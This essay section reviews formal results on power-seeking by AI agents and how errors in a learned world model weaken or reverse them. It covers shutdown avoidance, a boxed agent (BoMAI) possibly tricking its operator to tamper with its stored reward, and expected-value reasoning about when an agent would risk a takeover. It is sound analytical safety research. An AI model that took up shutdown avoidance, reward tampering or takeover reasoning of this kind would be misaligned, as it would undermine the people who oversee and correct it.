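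### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues describe each policy from a given state by the discounted time it would spend in each state, called a future here. If swapping some pairs of states turns every future available from a state s′ into one available from a state s, then the options at s contain a copy of the options at s′. In the fork, swapping the corridor with the hall, and the corridor's room with any one of the hall's rooms, turns the only left-hand future into a right-hand one.

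If s contains a copy of the options at s′, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make s more valuable than s′ as make s′ more valuable than s. This is because the swap turns every arrangement that favours s′ into one that favours s, and never turns two different arrangements into the same one. A similar theorem covers the choice between two actions, as long as the agent has no other way into the regions they lead to.

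These theorems assume an optimal policy, the true transition function and a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the state with more POWER isn't always the one most goals favour. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The first state gives access to both of the second's final outcomes and to one more, but it is a longer route to the two outcomes they share.

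### Counting the model's rooms

A learned model with finitely many states is a Markov decision process. A planner that finds the best plan in the model is therefore an optimal agent in that process, and the theorems apply to the options in the model. If those options are wrong, the branch that is optimal for most goals in the model may differ from the one that is optimal for most of them in reality.

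The table gives the share of reward arrangements for which the planner turns right at the fork, counting every room in the model, including the imaginary ones.

| Rooms behind the corridor in the model | Rooms behind the hall in the model | Share that favours the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 8 (correct) | 89% |
| 1 | 16 | 94% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 8 | 47% |
| 4 | 2 | 33% |

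Missing rooms weaken the tendency to turn right, but on their own they can reverse it only if all eight are missing. Imaginary rooms behind the corridor can reverse it even if the model shows the whole hall correctly. The two errors may occur together, because random mistakes tend to add options where there are few and remove them where there are many. In the last row, two thirds of the arrangements send the planner to the corridor, where it finds one room instead of the four in its model.

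An agent can have preferences about rooms that don't exist. For example, if it learned its reward function from images, it can score a predicted image of an imaginary room the same way it scores any other image.

The tendency to avoid shutdown should survive much larger gaps in the model. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. They prove that, for any reward function, most ways of rearranging its rewards among the states lead an agent that maximises its long-run average reward to avoid any given state of this kind, if it has alternatives. Suppose the agent could settle in any of 1,000 other states, and every state has a different reward. Shutdown is then best in only 0.1% of arrangements. If the model omits 99% of those other states, leaving ten, shutdown is still best in only one arrangement out of 11, or 9%.

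A learned model often won't satisfy the theorems' conditions exactly. Suppose it correctly predicts the corridor but gives each hall door only a 90% chance of opening, with no reward if the door stays shut. Rearranging outcomes can't turn a certainty into a 90% chance, so the theorem no longer applies. But if the rewards are independent and uniform, the planner still turns right for 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the required symmetry, and leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

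The paper also defines a version of POWER for agents that don't know their whole environment. This version replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. In the earlier example where two of the five outcomes are almost impossible to find, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 at the start. One that knows only the three easy outcomes scores 3/4, and one that knows all five scores 5/6. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense by improving its model, without moving to a different state.

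All these counts assume that the model stays the same when the reward function changes, which is reasonable for a model trained on a fixed dataset. But an agent that collects its own data may explore the hall under one reward function and never enter it under another. To cover that case, a theorem has to treat learning and planning as one procedure.

### Changing the goal has to change the decision

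Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, do this. They drop the requirement that agents act optimally and ask only whether changing the objective can redirect their decisions. Let θ be the objective and p(B | θ) the probability that the procedure ends in a set of outcomes B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if one rearrangement φ works for every objective:

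if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

For any objective, at least as many rearrangements then lead to B as to A. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same objective twice, at least n times as many lead to B as to A. This gives the fork's eight-to-one ratio, which the original theorem doesn't guarantee.

Many imperfect ways of choosing meet the condition. In a simplified Pac-Man example, the player can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the best outcome avoids the ghost in four of the six possible orders. So does an agent that picks the worst. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two orders where being eaten is worth 0, and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. More generally, the result holds for any procedure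 that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if the options have the right symmetry.

A planner with a faulty model can satisfy this condition for some types of error. Suppose the model's errors about the rooms' rewards are independent and drawn from the same distribution. If the corridor's room is the planner's most likely choice under one objective, swapping its reward with that of a hall room makes the hall room the most likely choice. The procedure therefore remains retargetable in eight ways, consistent with the 8/9 chance of turning right calculated earlier for such errors.

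Omitting rooms from the model leaves fewer ways to change the objective so that the planner goes to the hall. If the model includes only two of the hall's rooms, the guaranteed ratio falls from 8:1 to 2:1. If it includes none, no change to the objective can make the planner go there on purpose.

Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, the agent described earlier whose value estimates were often too high, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms doesn't affect where it goes. An agent that can explore three more rooms may stay for a key in the first room or leave for a sword, depending on which is worth more, so swapping the two rewards can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better exploration and planning generally make agents more retargetable.

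An error that always favours one branch can break the condition even if no rooms are missing. Suppose the planner subtracts a fixed amount c from the value of every hall room, for example as a penalty for uncertainty. If all nine rewards lie between 0.5 and 0.8 and c is 0.39, the planner turns left under every rearrangement. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the share of goals for which it turns right is

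8/9 − c + c⁹/9

The last term is tiny unless c is large, so a penalty of 0.1 lowers the share from 89% to 79%, and a penalty of about 0.39 lowers it to 50%. A bonus of 0.1 for the hall raises the share only to 96%, because most goals already favour turning right. Masking can therefore change the predicted share much more than amplification can. But amplification also increases how much an agent would give up to reach the hall, which the share doesn't measure.

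The theorems can still hold when the model has large errors, if it makes the same kinds of error everywhere. They are less likely to hold if the model is systematically wrong about option-rich states, which a shortage of data there might cause.

In a related result, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent whose training leaves its goals partly undetermined and which faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. They move the reward for shutdown to a state that the agent can visit repeatedly, without changing any reward in the training data. If the agent cares enough about later rewards, it then avoids shutdown. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent prefers a state where it can collect the same reward at every step over a single reward from shutdown, even if that state takes 458 steps longer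 to reach.

This argument has a problem in the new situation when the agent plans with a learned model. If the training data contain no information about the rewards in a state, they may also contain little about how to get there. The agent's goal could favour a distant state that the agent can't reliably find using its model, particularly if the route takes hundreds of steps.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

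These difficulties may persist as a model improves, because it can become accurate about everything the agent does without becoming accurate about what the agent could do. If the improvement brings the agent's decision procedure gradually closer to one with a power-seeking tendency, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the procedure will show that tendency after a finite time.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) faced this problem in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, where they designed an agent, BoMAI, that would have no reason to seek power over the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. It tries to maximise only the current episode's rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. Its rewards are therefore fixed before it can affect anything outside, so outside power can't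 increase them.

However, BoMAI has to learn this. Cohen and colleagues prove that its predictions about the results of its own policy become accurate in the limit, but at least two kinds of model can make those predictions accurately. The reward could be the number that the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. The two have always matched because nobody has tampered with the memory. If BoMAI believes the second model, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

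More experience won't help BoMAI choose between the two models if it keeps behaving in the same way. Each new observation multiplies the ratio of the models' probabilities by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that observation. If both models predicted it equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the first stays the same. Whether the agent thinks outside power is worth having then depends on its initial beliefs.

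Cohen and colleagues therefore choose initial beliefs that favour the harmless model. Other things being equal, a model's initial probability is proportional to βˡ (β to the power ℓ), where ℓ is the number of units of memory it uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. A model that simulates events outside the room during the episode should need more memory than one that simulates them only afterwards. If it needs ten more units and β is 0.1, its initial probability is ten billion times lower.

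The safety proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model with harmful incentives uses more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. As evidence, the researchers found that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but the proof needs a much more specific assumption. BoMAI is also a theoretical design that would take far too much computation to run.

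The problem it illustrates applies to ordinary planners too. If an agent always turns left at the fork, a model with an empty hall and one with sixteen rooms behind it fit the agent's experience equally well. Which model it learns depends on other data and on how its network generalises. A developer who tests the model only on the agent's usual behaviour can't tell the two apart, although the hall is worthless in one and overvalued in the other.

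### From useful power to catastrophe

Even with a perfect world model, the theorems wouldn't be a complete argument for catastrophic risk. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that power can be useful for many goals even if few agents pursue it, since agents usually care about more than one thing. Most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if they could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish this, but show that agents tend to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, which could be goals like saving whales.

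Masking adds to this objection, because it gives agents another reason not to pursue power that would be useful to them. Amplification weakens it.

Model errors also weaken one of Thorstad's reassurances. He argues that capable systems trained on human knowledge are unlikely to be misaligned badly enough for the power-seeking argument to hold. His example is GPT-4o, an older language model, which refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. But his question described the harm. An agent that makes its own plans would have to predict the harm before it could object, and errors in its world model could cause it to miss the harm.

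Suppose an agent can gain 10 by taking over a budget, with a 20% chance of harm that it values at −100. The expected value is 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent should refuse. If it has the same values but its model estimates the chance of harm at 5%, it calculates an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5 and goes ahead. Good values therefore aren't enough to rule out harmful power-seeking if the model underestimates the harm, though this doesn't establish the strong claim that Thorstad asks for.

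Thorstad also objects to predicting agents' behaviour by counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that if agents really would choose Dreamland, designers could reduce the danger by teaching them about it. If agents would instead treat all its states as much the same, he thinks counting states was already a poor guide to their behaviour.

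A world model can create a Dreamland by mistake. Suppose it splits the corridor's single room into 80 versions that differ only in their lighting. The model then has 88 rooms, and only 8 of them are behind the hall. If each version has its own reward, the planner turns right for 9% of arrangements. If the goal ignores lighting, all 80 versions have the same reward and the figure returns to 89%. The number of states in a model therefore predicts little unless the agent's goals distinguish between them.

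Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's rewards gives weak evidence about the agent that someone actually trained. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. This is a strong objection to treating the fork's eight-to-one ratio as a forecast for a particular AI system. It applies equally to model errors, because even if most conceivable errors hid the value of power, a particular model's errors would still depend on its data and training.

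### When an agent could control almost everything

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of the claim. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility and that we know almost nothing about their goals. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger position expands the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

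The simplest case is survival. With some idealisation, an agent that survives can do nothing and so produce the same results as if it had been shut down. A model can therefore be wrong about most of the agent's options and still make survival look at least as good as shutdown, as long as it correctly predicts that the agent could do nothing. A penalty for uncertainty could still reverse the choice.

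Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict all of these choices. Suppose there are nine outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other eight equally likely. Another gives the agent's chosen outcome a probability of 3/11 and each of the others 1/11. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally should choose the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, over the second, where it avoids it with probability 10/11. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second position, where it gets that outcome with probability 3/11 instead of 1/8.

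Model errors can turn an easy comparison into one of these trade-offs. Suppose the model has learned that the hall leads to eight rooms but not which door leads where, so it predicts a random one of the eight behind every door. If one of the nine rooms is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the planner turns right for eight of the nine possible goals, for a 1/8 chance of reaching the good room. If one room is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1, it turns left for eight of the nine, because a certain reward of 1 is better than a 7/8 chance of it. With an accurate model, the corridor would never be better for a goal of the second kind, because the hall always has a room worth 1.

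Trade-offs matter less as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. He concludes that the theorems are more informative about agents with a good chance of such control than about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals face strong opposition and seeking power is risky.

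A planner responds to the control it expects to have, and its model may be least reliable about positions that nobody has held. Suppose an agent's current position is worth 0.5, absolute power is worth 1, and a failed attempt to get it is worth 0. The agent should accept up to a 50% risk of failure. If its model predicts that absolute power is worth only 0.6, it will accept at most a 17% risk. If absolute power is actually worth 0.6 and the model predicts 1, the agent will accept up to a 50% risk when it should stop at 17%.

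The model's estimate of the chance of success can also be wrong. If it underestimates how much people would resist a takeover, an agent in a world full of rivals may believe it is close to absolute power. Tarsney's argument then predicts that the agent is likely to attempt a takeover, whether or not it could succeed. A model that overestimates resistance would keep an agent from trying even when it has a real chance of success.
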